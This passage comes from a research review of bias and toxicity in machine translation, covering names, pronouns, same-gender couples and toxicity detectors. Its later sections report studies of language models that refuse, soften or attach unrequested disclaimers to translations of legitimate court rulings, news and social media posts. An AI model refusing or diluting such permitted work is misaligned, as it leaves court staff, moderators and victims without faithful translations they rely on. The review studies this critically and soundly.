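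Only one of these experiments was designed to separate the effect of a name's origin from that of its frequency. In *Who Are We Talking About?*, Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022) studied English speeches in the European Parliament. They recorded the nationality of each person mentioned and tested one system that transcribes English speech and three that translate it directly into French, Spanish or Italian.

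The systems got 50% of names right when the names occurred at least three times in the training data, and 7% when they were rarer. Averaged over the four systems, accuracy was 54% for the names of British people and 29% for other names, but British names occurred about twice as often in the training data.

The researchers therefore removed randomly chosen training examples with British names until the two groups had the same average frequency. They repeated this with three different random selections. Accuracy was then 32.8% for British names and 23.6% for the others. The gap had shrunk from 25 percentage points to 9, so frequency accounted for almost two-thirds of the original gap.

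The remaining gap is less certain than it looks because the published percentages imply only 17 to 22 British name words per language. In French, the gap after balancing was 3 points, which is less than one word in a sample of that size. Balancing the average also does not match individual names.

Still, there is a plausible mechanism, because systems trained on English speech tended to transcribe other sounds as English words. One transcribed "Ingrid Betancourt" as "English Tibetan core". When Gaido and colleagues added speech in other languages to the training data, transcription accuracy for names from those languages rose by 17 points, compared with 2.5 points for names from languages they hadn't added. The speaker's nationality made little difference.

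This mechanism concerns sound, so the 9-point gap shouldn't be applied to written translation, where a system can often copy a name letter by letter. The control for frequency is more widely useful. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sandoval and colleagues controlled for frequency, and their gaps could shrink too if they did.

### Same-gender couples

Spanish "su" can mean "his" or "her", so a system translating "La abogada besó a su esposa" (a woman lawyer kissed her wife) into English has to use the lawyer's gender to choose the pronoun. In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) tested translations of such sentences from French, Italian and Spanish into English.

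The test combined 50 occupations, each in a masculine and a feminine form, with five activities and six words for partners, producing up to 3,000 sentences per language. Google, Amazon and Microsoft translated them, and a translation counted as correct if "his" or "her" matched the gender of the subject.

Amazon did best, with nearly 100% accuracy for different-gender couples and about 50% for same-gender couples. Its score for different-gender couples may not come from processing the sentence's meaning, because a system that always writes "his wife" and "her husband" would get all of those couples right and every same-gender couple wrong.

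The choice of partner word mattered more than anything else in the researchers' regression. Its coefficients imply these accuracies for French sentences about a woman with a female partner, in an occupation with average income, age and share of women:

| Service | "Fiancée" | "Wife" |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79% | 16% |
| Google | 64% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 4% |

The phrase "his wife" is probably so common in English that it outweighs the gender of the subject. Accuracy was also lower for male couples, for sentences in Italian and for better-paid occupations. It ranged from 15% for judges to 64% for athletes. The occupational data come from US statistics, which may not suit the countries where people speak these languages.

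Stewart and Mihalcea did not control for how often same-gender couples appear in training text. But rarity excuses these errors less than it excuses errors with names, because "lawyer" and "wife" are common words even if their combination is rare, and the source determines the correct pronoun. Some masculine subjects are less clear, because Spanish speakers may call a woman lawyer "el abogado", and "her husband" could then be right. That ambiguity does not excuse "his wife" after "la abogada", which marks the lawyer as a woman.

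### Singular "they" and newly coined pronouns

Some people use neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as "xe" or "ey". In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) put eight sets of pronouns into 20 sentence patterns. The sets were "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey", "vam" (from "vampire"), an emoji and the digit 0. With one extra form of "themselves", this made 164 English sentences.

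Google, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL translated them into Danish, French, German and Italian, and Google and Bing also translated them into Farsi. Native speakers then judged the grammar and meaning of each translation and what had happened to the pronoun.

The share of grammatical translations was up to 16 percentage points lower than with "he" and "she", and the share that preserved the full meaning was up to 47 points lower. Even with the common pronoun "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

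The services translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time, but copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in about 58% of cases and the digit in 74%. Copying can be sensible, but it often produced errors, such as translating "Olivia found eir ring" as "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. When the services did translate "xe" or "ey", they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.

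Neopronouns are rare almost by definition, and the study included no equally rare words unrelated to gender for comparison. Emoji pronouns are the clearest case with a possible alternative explanation, because errors on them may partly reflect a general weakness with symbols. *Do Not Change Me* (2025), a study of text that should stay the same in translation, found that five translation models preserved emoji less than 5.5% of the time. However, the commercial services that Lauscher and colleagues tested copied the emoji 68% of the time.

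Rarity is a weaker explanation for the results with more familiar pronouns. In a smaller test of 48 sentences, a third of which contained the gender-neutral Danish pronoun "hen", the services translated "hen" as "he" about 72% of the time and never as "they".

Newer systems have similar problems with "they". Jourdan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, translated singular "they" with a French plural pronoun more than 80% of the time when the pronoun stood far from the person's job title.

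Results are similar for real dialogue. In the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (GITT, 2026), Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem examined 36 pronouns for a non-binary character in the television series *Sex Education*. In April 2025, the commercial system ModernMT translated 26 of them as the Dutch plural "ze", including all 19 cases of "they" as a subject. The human subtitlers used recognised non-binary forms for 29 and avoided a pronoun or used a neutral reflexive for the rest.

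General language models may fail differently from dedicated translation systems. In the same GITT volume, Lardelli compared 12 translations by dedicated systems with 16 by language models, all from German fiction into Italian. The dedicated systems switched between masculine and feminine for the same non-binary character. The language models used inclusive forms such as the ending "ə", but sometimes produced impossible words and often used the feminine instead. The sample is small, and the 12 participants chose their own tools and prompts for at least part of the work.

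A correct translation of a neopronoun is also hard to define. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 44 people from groups likely to be affected and found no consensus. The most popular option was an equivalent pronoun in the target language, but others preferred to keep the original pronoun or avoid pronouns.

### Religion, caste, disability and dialect

None of these experiments compared religions, castes, disabilities or dialects. The Chinese test came closest by including "Jewish", but as one of eight terms for race and nationality. A study of Google Translate, *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025), leaves age, nationality, race and religion to future research.

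*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) uses a different method to look for racial and sociocultural bias in translations by language models. Its program flags a translation if a listed kind of name or keyword appears in only the machine translation or only the human one, and the two differ enough in meaning. Because the test doesn't change the identity of the person in the source, a flag doesn't show that identity caused the difference. For example, a system that drops the word "Muslim" may be treating Muslims differently, or it may drop all kinds of adjectives.

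## Large-scale scans for insults the source did not contain

An added insult can appear anywhere in a translation, so testers don't know which word to watch, as they do when they change one pronoun or name at a time. Most translations contain no added insult, so to find enough cases, researchers translate large sets of sentences, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and have a program search the output. Meta ran most of these scans and also built the detectors and most of the translation models involved.

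### How an insult gets in

Added toxicity can come from a mistranslated word or from a hallucination, which has no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues give an example of each in *No Language Left Behind*. The English translation of a Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's second claw had "penis" instead of "claw". A Wolof sentence about biological clocks became a remark about "self-absorbed idiots who live in their own little world".

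Training pairs that are not proper translations of each other may contribute to both. The same team searched its parallel text for offensive words, read a sample of the matches, and found that many came from such pairs, with the offensive content on one side only. Researchers have tried removing these pairs, among other remedies.

### Word lists

ETOX, the detector used in the earliest scans, is a set of word lists for 200 languages. Professional translators started from an English list of profanities, insults, slurs, sexual terms and bullying expressions, and could add about forty local items. The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143, partly because languages such as Czech need many inflected forms of each word. ETOX flags a translation if it contains at least one entry as a whole word, so "bass" does not match "ass". Anyone can see which word caused a flag, but ETOX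 can't distinguish the insult "prick" from the prick of a needle, and it misses threats made up of ordinary words.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the lists on English comments, 13.8% of which human readers had labelled toxic. The English list found 71% of the toxic comments, and 63% of the comments it flagged were toxic. They then machine-translated the comments and ran the other lists on the translations. For languages with reasonably good translations, the lists found an average of only 23% of the toxic comments. Some translations may have dropped the insult, but a low ETOX rate can also mean that the list is poor.

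Flags become less reliable when toxicity is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 translations contain an added insult, and a detector catches 7 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless translations. About 100 of its 107 flags will be false. The evaluation of Meta's speech translation model in *SeamlessM4T* (2023) had this problem. People checked the flagged translations from English and found that 80% to 84% were false alarms.

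### Classifiers on sentence embeddings

MuTox, which Meta introduced in *Seamless* (2023), scores whole sentences for toxicity instead of looking up words. An encoder called SONAR converts each sentence into an embedding, and a small network trained on labelled examples converts the embedding into a toxicity score. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings in different languages, so the network can also score sentences in languages it wasn't trained on.

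To train and test the classifier in *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had people label 20,000 recorded utterances each in English and Spanish, and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. On transcripts of the test recordings, ETOX found 35% of the toxic utterances, and 17% of its flags were correct. MuTox found 58% when set so that about 30% of its flags were correct. ETOX caught more than 80% of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and threats, and it caught nothing in Urdu or Chinese. The worst English entries in its word list were mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool". These percentages don't carry over to ordinary text, because the researchers had selected many of the utterances with ETOX or a similar tool.

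The two detectors barely agreed. Their results had a correlation of 0.06, or 0.12 when MuTox used the same transcripts as ETOX.

OmniTOX has the same design with a newer encoder that covers 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report in *Omnilingual MT* a mean AUC of 0.86 for OmniTOX and 0.80 for MuTox. An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% of the time. They had labelled data for only 30 languages, where the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. OmniTOX's accuracy in the other 1,570 or so languages is unknown. A version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82 across the 30, so the method transfers between languages to some extent. But most of the 30 are widely written national languages, and the encoder may represent smaller ones less well.

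Alastruey and colleagues also note that the encoder was not explicitly trained to preserve differences in offensiveness. If the encoder gives similar embeddings to a neutral word and a slur for the same group, OmniTOX could miss translations that replace the neutral word with the slur.

### HolisticBias in 164 languages

Formal text rarely triggers added toxicity, so a 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. A program generates most of them by inserting a descriptor and a noun into a template, as in "I am a disabled parent." The set uses 30 nouns, and its nearly 600 descriptors cover 13 demographic axes such as ability, age, religion and sexual orientation. ETOX finds no toxic words in the English sentences, so any match in a translation is new.

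They translated every sentence into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200 model, producing about 78 million translations. The share that ETOX flagged ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the language, and averaged 0.36%. It was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All of these except Tswana and Indonesian are low-resource by the researchers' definition, meaning they have at most a million public sentence pairs with any other language.

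The 5% maximum partly reflects the method, because the researchers removed languages with higher rates after judging their word lists faulty. They also left out Hindi, Bengali, Thai and 31 others, mostly because ETOX could not reliably split the text into words. Among the remaining languages, the rate had almost no correlation with translation quality (−0.06). Differences between languages may therefore reflect the word lists as much as the translations.

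The axis with the highest rate, at 3.0% of translations, consists of nonce words and does not describe any real group. These words are mostly invented terms, such as "blicket" and "tulver", and have no correct translation. One of them, "doff", had an especially high rate in the 3.3-billion-parameter model but not in a smaller version. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have associated it with "dof", South African slang for "stupid".

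Sexual orientation came next at 1.5%, followed by gender and sex at 0.7% and ability at 0.4%. The system often translated "queer", "gay" and "lesbian" as toxic words. In Spanish and Catalan, for example, "queer" could become "marica", an insult for gay men that is related in meaning to the English word but much more offensive.

Each descriptor appears in about 780 sentences, and the system did not always translate it the same way. "Queer" led to toxic translations of 374 sentences into Kinyarwanda, 218 into French and 24 into Catalan. Because of this repetition, a few descriptors can account for most of a language's rate. One descriptor with a toxic translation in every sentence would add 0.16 percentage points, so the average rate of 0.36% is equivalent to about two such descriptors out of nearly 600.

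Some of the toxic words are unrelated to the descriptor. When the researchers matched each toxic word to the English word it most likely came from, 76% matched a descriptor, 17% another word in the template and 7% the noun. In Yoruba and Luo, most matched a template word, nearly always "worst" in sentences like "I think disabled parents are the worst." The high rates in these two languages are therefore weak evidence that the system insults any particular group.

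### The human check in eight directions

Native speakers then checked every flagged translation in eight of the target languages. The table gives their results and also shows the confirmed cases as a share of all 472,991 translations into each language.

| Target language | Flagged | False alarms | Confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 | 20 | 0.004% |
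| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 4,951 | 1.05% |

Overall, 94% of the flags were correct. The same model also translated FLORES-200, a test set of formal sentences from Wikimedia sites, but 32 of its 37 flagged translations in these languages were false alarms. The accuracy of ETOX therefore depends heavily on the text, as well as on the language.

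To look for missed cases, the linguists read 255 to 280 unflagged translations per language. They found toxic words in 2.9% of the French sample, about 15 times the share of all French translations that ETOX had flagged. The sample came from the axes, templates and nouns most likely to cause toxicity, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but it suggests that ETOX may miss many cases in French. In traditional Chinese, where ETOX flagged nothing, they found two cases. Even these counts are too low, because the linguists were told to include only variant forms of words already on the list, which left out insults the list lacked altogether.

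### Source contribution

The 2022 study also tried to separate mistranslations from hallucinations. It used ALTI+, a method that estimates how much each source word, and each word already written in the translation, influenced the next word. For word t of the translation, every earlier word and every source word s gets a share r(t, s), and the shares add up to 1. The source contribution is the total share of the source words:

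C(t) = sum of r(t, s) over all source words s

In the Kurdish example, "penis" had a source contribution of 0.68, which fits a misreading of the word for "claw". In the Wolof example, "idiots" had a source contribution of only 0.35, so it depended more on the English words the model had already produced, especially "self-absorbed". For comparison, the figure for "Nazis" in a correct translation from German was 0.77.

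Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination. Among words that matched a descriptor, 54.4% of the toxic ones fell below this threshold, but so did 45.2% of the harmless ones. The first figure therefore can't be read as the share of insults that were hallucinated. The average source contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones. In 84% of the languages with added toxicity, the median differed significantly between toxic and harmless translations, but with so many sentences per language, even tiny differences can be significant. The measure can illustrate how a particular insult arose, but it can't reliably identify which insults were hallucinated.

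It was more informative in combination with a measure of how consistently the system translates a descriptor. The researchers compared the translations of each descriptor across the 30 nouns, with the template held constant, and calculated the Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the different translations. G is 0 if the descriptor always gets the same translation and 0.97 if it gets 30 different ones. When G was above 0.9 and the source contribution was below 40%, 0.60% of translations had a toxic word for the descriptor, compared with 0.30% overall. This agrees with the result for nonce words, since the system seems to be guessing in both cases. But more than 99% of the translations in this range were harmless, and about 78% of the toxic ones were outside it, so the researchers offer this combination as a partial explanation, not as a way to detect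 insults.

### Multilingual versions of the test

HolisticBias is only in English, so it can't be used to test translation into English. It also has no human translations, so it can't measure translation quality. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) had professionals translate 325 of its sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the language requires them. They made the set deliberately difficult by including, among its 118 descriptors, 44 that had produced the most toxicity in the earlier scan and another 45 whose translations had been inconsistent.

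They used it mainly to compare how well NLLB-200 translates masculine and feminine sentences in 26 languages. Translations out of English scored about 8 points higher on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on pieces of words, against masculine references than against feminine ones. The gap was 26.4 points in Arabic and 22.6 in Spanish. The English sentences leave the gender open, so the gap is another measure of the masculine default. In Spanish, "I'm an alcoholic" became masculine, but "I'm a homemaker" became feminine.

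In the other direction, the masculine versions scored 3.8 points higher. Both versions have the same English reference, so gender endings can't cause this gap. The researchers attribute it to mistranslations of some feminine sentences. Some of the gap may come from accurate translations, because a system that translates Spanish "amigas" as "female friends" loses points against a reference that has only "friends". The Basque study described earlier adapted its references to match each version and found hardly any difference in quality.

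Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, expanded the test to about 6 million sentences in eight languages. Translators wrote all the necessary grammatical forms of the templates and descriptors separately, and a program combined them with translated nouns. On sentences about "kids" and "veterans", the researchers found gender gaps in the same directions as the 2023 study. Masculine versions scored 12.2 points higher on chrF, a character-based measure, when translating from English and 3.9 points higher when translating into English.

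They also scanned for added toxicity with both detectors, using the human translations to reduce false alarms. With ETOX, they counted a translation only if it contained more listed words than both the source and the human translation. With MuTox, they counted it only if it scored above 0.9 and the human translation scored below 0.5. The highest rates were 1.7% with ETOX and 2.3% with MuTox. The ability axis had the highest rate in translations out of English, and body type had the highest in translations into English. In 2022, sexual orientation had the highest rate of any real group. The ranking of groups seems to depend on the languages, sentences and detector.

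### The Omnilingual MT evaluation

In March 2026, Alastruey and colleagues used OmniTOX to evaluate Omnilingual MT, Meta's family of translation models for 1,600 languages. A classifier can give higher scores to one language than to another even when the sentences are equally harmless. To correct for this, they used BOUQuET, a set of harmless sentences with professional translations, and calculated the mean score μ for each language. For every translation they then computed

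Δ = (target score − target μ) − (source score − source μ)

The scores are logits, which convert to a probability of toxicity through p = 1 / (1 + e^−score). A translation counts as added toxicity if its Δ exceeds a threshold and its probability of toxicity is above 0.20. The researchers set the Δ threshold separately for each language pair so that only about 5% of BOUQuET's own translations exceed it. The 0.20 cutoff filters out large relative changes between two very low scores.

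Suppose the mean score is −5 in English and −3 in the target language, and the threshold for Δ is 2. The table shows three invented translations.

| | Source score | Target score | Δ | Probability for target | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −1.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.18 | No |
| B | −4 | +0.5 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| C | −6 | −1.8 | 1.2 − (−1) = 2.2 | 0.14 | No |

In A, the score rises by 2.5 points from source to target, but 2 of these points come from the difference between the languages. B meets both conditions. C passes the threshold for Δ, but its translation is still unlikely to be toxic.

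The second condition uses the uncorrected score, so it brings back part of the problem the subtraction was meant to solve. A probability of 0.20 corresponds to a score of about −1.4. To reach that score, a sentence has to be 4.6 points above average in a language with a mean of −6, but only 0.6 points above average in a language with a mean of −2.

The researchers tested two of their own models, as well as the older NLLB-200 and Google's general language model Gemma 3, on translations between English and the other languages in BOUQuET, which then had 207 languages. The rates of added insults were all below 1.5%.

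| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 3B | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity, but they acknowledge that BOUQuET may rarely trigger the error. Their results support the conclusion for harmless everyday sentences, at least in the languages where OmniTOX works. They report no rate for human translations, which would have shown how many flags to expect from a system that adds no toxicity. They also evaluate only added toxicity, which they say troubles users more than deleted toxicity.

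### Why 5% and 1.5% are not a trend

The 5% rate of added toxicity from 2022 is the highest for any single language, while the 2026 rates, which are below 1.5%, are averages over many languages. The comparable 2022 figure is the average for translation out of English, 0.36%, so these results don't show that added toxicity fell.

Even the averages don't show progress. When translating out of English, NLLB-200 had a rate of 0.36% in 2022 and 0.07% in 2026. Both studies apparently tested the same 3.3-billion-parameter model, so the drop must come from differences in testing. In 2022, researchers used sentences about identity groups, including "I hate" sentences and invented words, and counted any translation with a listed word. In 2026, they used harmless sentences, a classifier and two thresholds. The set of languages also changed.

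The choice of test can reverse which direction of translation gets more flags. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran ETOX on NLLB-200's translations of formal text and flagged 0.80% of those out of English and 0.27% of those into English. With OmniTOX and BOUQuET, a smaller version of NLLB-200 had about 16 times as many flags into English as out of it. Some of this may be due to the raw-score condition, if OmniTOX gives higher scores to toxic sentences in English than in languages with little labelled data.

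Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) compared the same system with and without a method that suppresses toxic words during translation. In the 2026 evaluation, all three newer systems had lower rates of added toxicity into English than NLLB-200, and Gemma 3's rate was less than a quarter of NLLB-200's. This is some evidence of improvement, although the test text seldom triggers the error. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that future evaluations could use the 2024 version of HolisticBias instead.

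## Tests of how models translate violent, sexual and offensive text

The scans for insults added in translation mainly use harmless source sentences, so they give little evidence of whether a system keeps insults that are in the source. A good translation of a violent or obscene source has to be equally violent or obscene. A system can fail by dropping the offensive part, softening it, commenting on it or refusing to translate.

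Many readers need translations to preserve offensive content. A court has to know exactly what a witness says an attacker did, and a newspaper that reports a politician's slur has to convey that it was a slur. Social media companies need this too. According to a leaked document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Facebook uses automatic translation so that English-speaking reviewers can judge posts in other languages. If the translation softens a threat, the reviewer may leave it online. The study found a statistically significant difference between two groups' judgements of whether content was permissible, and treats this as evidence of the risk.

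### A benchmark from Swiss criminal cases

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries in languages they know. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models routinely refuse such passages or respond with warnings.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from public court rulings. The researchers searched more than 15,000 documents for long paragraphs containing at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, and found 648. Three language models compared these paragraphs in pairs and judged which described the more severe harm. The researchers kept the 100 most severe, of which 89 concern sexual content or minors and 11 concern physical violence. They selected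 passages by severity rather than by whether models refused them, because a test based on certain models' refusals would depend on those models and favour others that resemble them.

The extracts were in German or French, so the researchers used a language model to translate each one into the other languages, including Italian and English, which gave them 400 passages. For each passage, they wrote six translation requests (three target languages, with the instruction in either the source or the target language) and seven summary requests, for a total of 5,200 prompts. Five open models answered every prompt three times, producing 7,200 translations per model. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal or included a disclaimer.

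The table gives the percentage of translations with each fault, overall and by target language.

| | All | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Refusals, GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Disclaimers, Llama 3.3 70B | 9.4 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Disclaimers, Apertus 70B | 8.1 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
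| Disclaimers, Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

The fifth model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.0% on both faults. Gemma refused only 0.2% of translations but added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, and to two in five of those into English. A test that counted only refusals would therefore rate it almost as highly as Qwen. Wuhrmann and colleagues object that disclaimers distract court staff and can look like attempts to influence their view of a case. In a translation, a reader who can't check the source may also mistake an added sentence about a "horrific act" for the court's own words.

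The target language had a large effect, which differed between models. Llama refused about one in seven translations into French and one in fifty into German. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training that covers languages unevenly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the training.

The language of the instruction had a more consistent effect. Both Llama and GPT-OSS refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A factor of 2.6 would raise a 4% refusal rate to about 10%. This is the benchmark's best evidence of cause and effect, because only the language of the instruction changes.

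The researchers attribute 27% of the variation in the results to chance differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, so a clerk who is refused a translation may get one by asking again.

The two models that refused did so less often when translating than when summarising. The difference was larger for GPT-OSS, which refused 7.0% of translation requests and 14.7% of summary requests. The pattern for disclaimers varied by model. Gemma added them to 26.5% of translations and 8.2% of summaries, while Apertus added them slightly more often to summaries than to translations.

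These figures don't estimate how often a court clerk would encounter a refusal, because the passages are the worst of 648. In a check with summaries, refusals and disclaimers became rare beyond roughly the worst hundred. The thousands of translations also come from only 100 extracts, so a few passages can shift a percentage noticeably. No human experts checked the judges' labels. The three judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals but less well on disclaimers, so the disclaimer rates are approximate.

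### Refusals of news and social media posts

Refusals are much rarer in ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, on 997 general sentences, translated in all 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of the 19,940 translations (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers read all of these cases and found subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, manslaughter, drugs and explosives. Google Translate skipped none of the controversial sentences.

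A model correctly translated the English test sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its content filter blocked the translation into Czech. The sentence contains nothing obscene and could come from a news report. Llama's refusals to translate into French showed the same dependence on the target language.

A refusal can also hide abuse from a moderator. Some moderation systems translate posts into English and then run an English toxicity classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of this method in 17 languages, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the posts. If the classifier receives a harmless reply such as "I can't help with that" instead of a translation, it could pass a hateful post.

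The study used a program to flag refusals, and people then checked a sample of at least ten flagged answers from each dataset. All the sampled answers in Thai and German were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. If the Arabic sample is typical, the automatic count for that language is two and a half times the true number. The samples are too small to correct the counts precisely, but they give reason to distrust comparisons of refusal rates between languages. The same model refused less in every language after further training on translation examples, which suggests that the refusals came from its earlier tuning rather than from difficulty translating the posts.

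Refusals may also depend on whom a text attacks. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the text targeted people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Rewriting is a different task from translation, so this is only indirect evidence. If translation follows the same pattern, people attacked for one of these reasons would find it harder to get the abuse translated for the police than people attacked for other reasons.

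### Softened wording

Softening is harder to detect than refusal because the reader receives a fluent translation with no sign that anything is missing. It is also harder to score, because a weaker swear word may be the most natural equivalent in the target language, and a judge needs a sense of how offensive words are in both languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score softening in the Swiss benchmark, but their three judges could not do so consistently, and the team dropped the measure. Qwen's score of 0.0% therefore doesn't establish that its translations were faithful, since it may have softened passages that other models refused.

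Better figures exist for paraphrase within English. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) draws on 23,347 sentences from the web, each containing one of 599 slurs, vulgar words or similar expressions. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, as 1 (formal or polite), 2 (informal), 3 (derogatory) or 4 (taboo).

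| Rating of the original | Average change in the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 |
| Informal | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | −0.87 |
| Taboo | −1.70 |

A sentence in the top category can only stay there or move down, so disagreement between raters would make some translations seem softer even if they weren't. But the average fall was 1.7 steps out of a possible 3, which is probably too large for disagreement alone to explain. In one example, the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual". It refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, or 0.3%, so a count of refusals would have missed nearly all of the change.

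GPT-4o-mini might soften text less when translating than when paraphrasing, because only a request to paraphrase invites new wording. *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a conference talk about hate speech in film and television subtitles, tested translation directly. The researchers translated selected subtitles from English into Italian with Google Translate and three generations of Gemini. Google Translate kept the hate speech at full strength. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised it, and the latest versions refused the task. The study is qualitative and gives no rates, but its results agree with Kot and colleagues' finding that the dedicated system translates what general models may not. They also suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily more faithful.

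### Censorship in translation services

Some translation services use rules to remove text. In a 2024 study, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested five services available in China, run by Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft (Bing). They found 11,634 rules that trigger the removal of text, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship. Only Alibaba displayed a notice when it removed text.

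The rules are overwhelmingly political. In a random sample of 286 rules, most concerned dissidents, Communist Party leaders, the Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement or criticism of the government, and one concerned erotic content. Any of 15 ways of writing President Xi Jinping's name, including "xijinping" in Latin letters, caused Tencent's service to remove the entire translation, not just the sentence with the name.

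The study led the news site Rest of World to call Bing the harshest of these services. Chiu (2024) reported in *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'* that Bing also blocks the entire translation if the text mentions Xi. That ranking depends partly on the direction of translation, because Bing and Alibaba check only the text that the user enters, and most of the rules are in Chinese. Someone who translates a foreign article into Chinese therefore loses less with these two than with the others, which also check the output. The number of rules is also a poor measure of severity, because one rule about a president's name can affect more texts than a thousand rules about obscure phrases.

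These filters can also leave an innocent-looking translation. An older South China Morning Post report, *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app*, describes a test of the Chinese company's app. The app translated "Taiwan independence" into Chinese as only "Taiwan", and a spoken "Tiananmen massacre" as only the character for "big". Baidu's app showed no similar restrictions at the time, but the Citizen Lab later found that Baidu's translation service was among the five that were censoring.

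### Reversed meanings and other critical errors

A translation can keep every offensive word and still mislead. For an annual competition at the machine translation conference WMT, Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, defined a critical error as a change of meaning that misleads the reader and may have consequences for health, safety, legal matters, reputation, religion or money. The error may come from a mistranslation, an invention or an omission. They used five categories:

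- **Toxicity:** hate, violence or profanity appears, disappears or changes.
- **Health and safety:** the error could put the reader at risk.
- **Names:** a person, place or organisation is missing, wrong or unrecognisable.
- **Sentiment and negation:** a negation appears or disappears, or a positive statement becomes negative or the reverse.
- **Numbers:** a number, date, time or unit is wrong or missing.

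The toxicity category covers added and deleted toxicity. The sentiment category also covers changes short of a full reversal, such as "possibly" becoming "with certainty". In a witness statement, that change could turn a doubtful identification into a firm one. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* used the same five categories in 2026.

Specia and colleagues had a translation model translate about 10,000 English comments by Wikipedia users into four languages. Three professional translators marked the errors in each sentence, and a sentence counted as critical if at least two of them found a critical error of any kind. The share of critical sentences was 9% in Japanese, 16% in Chinese, 17% in Czech and 28% in German.

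These rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary text, because the comments came from collections made for research on toxic language. The figures leave out some of the worst translations, because the annotators set aside sentences that they could not understand or that had too many errors to mark, about 1% of the German set and 11% of the Chinese. The published labels combine all five categories, so the rates don't show how often a translation reversed the meaning.

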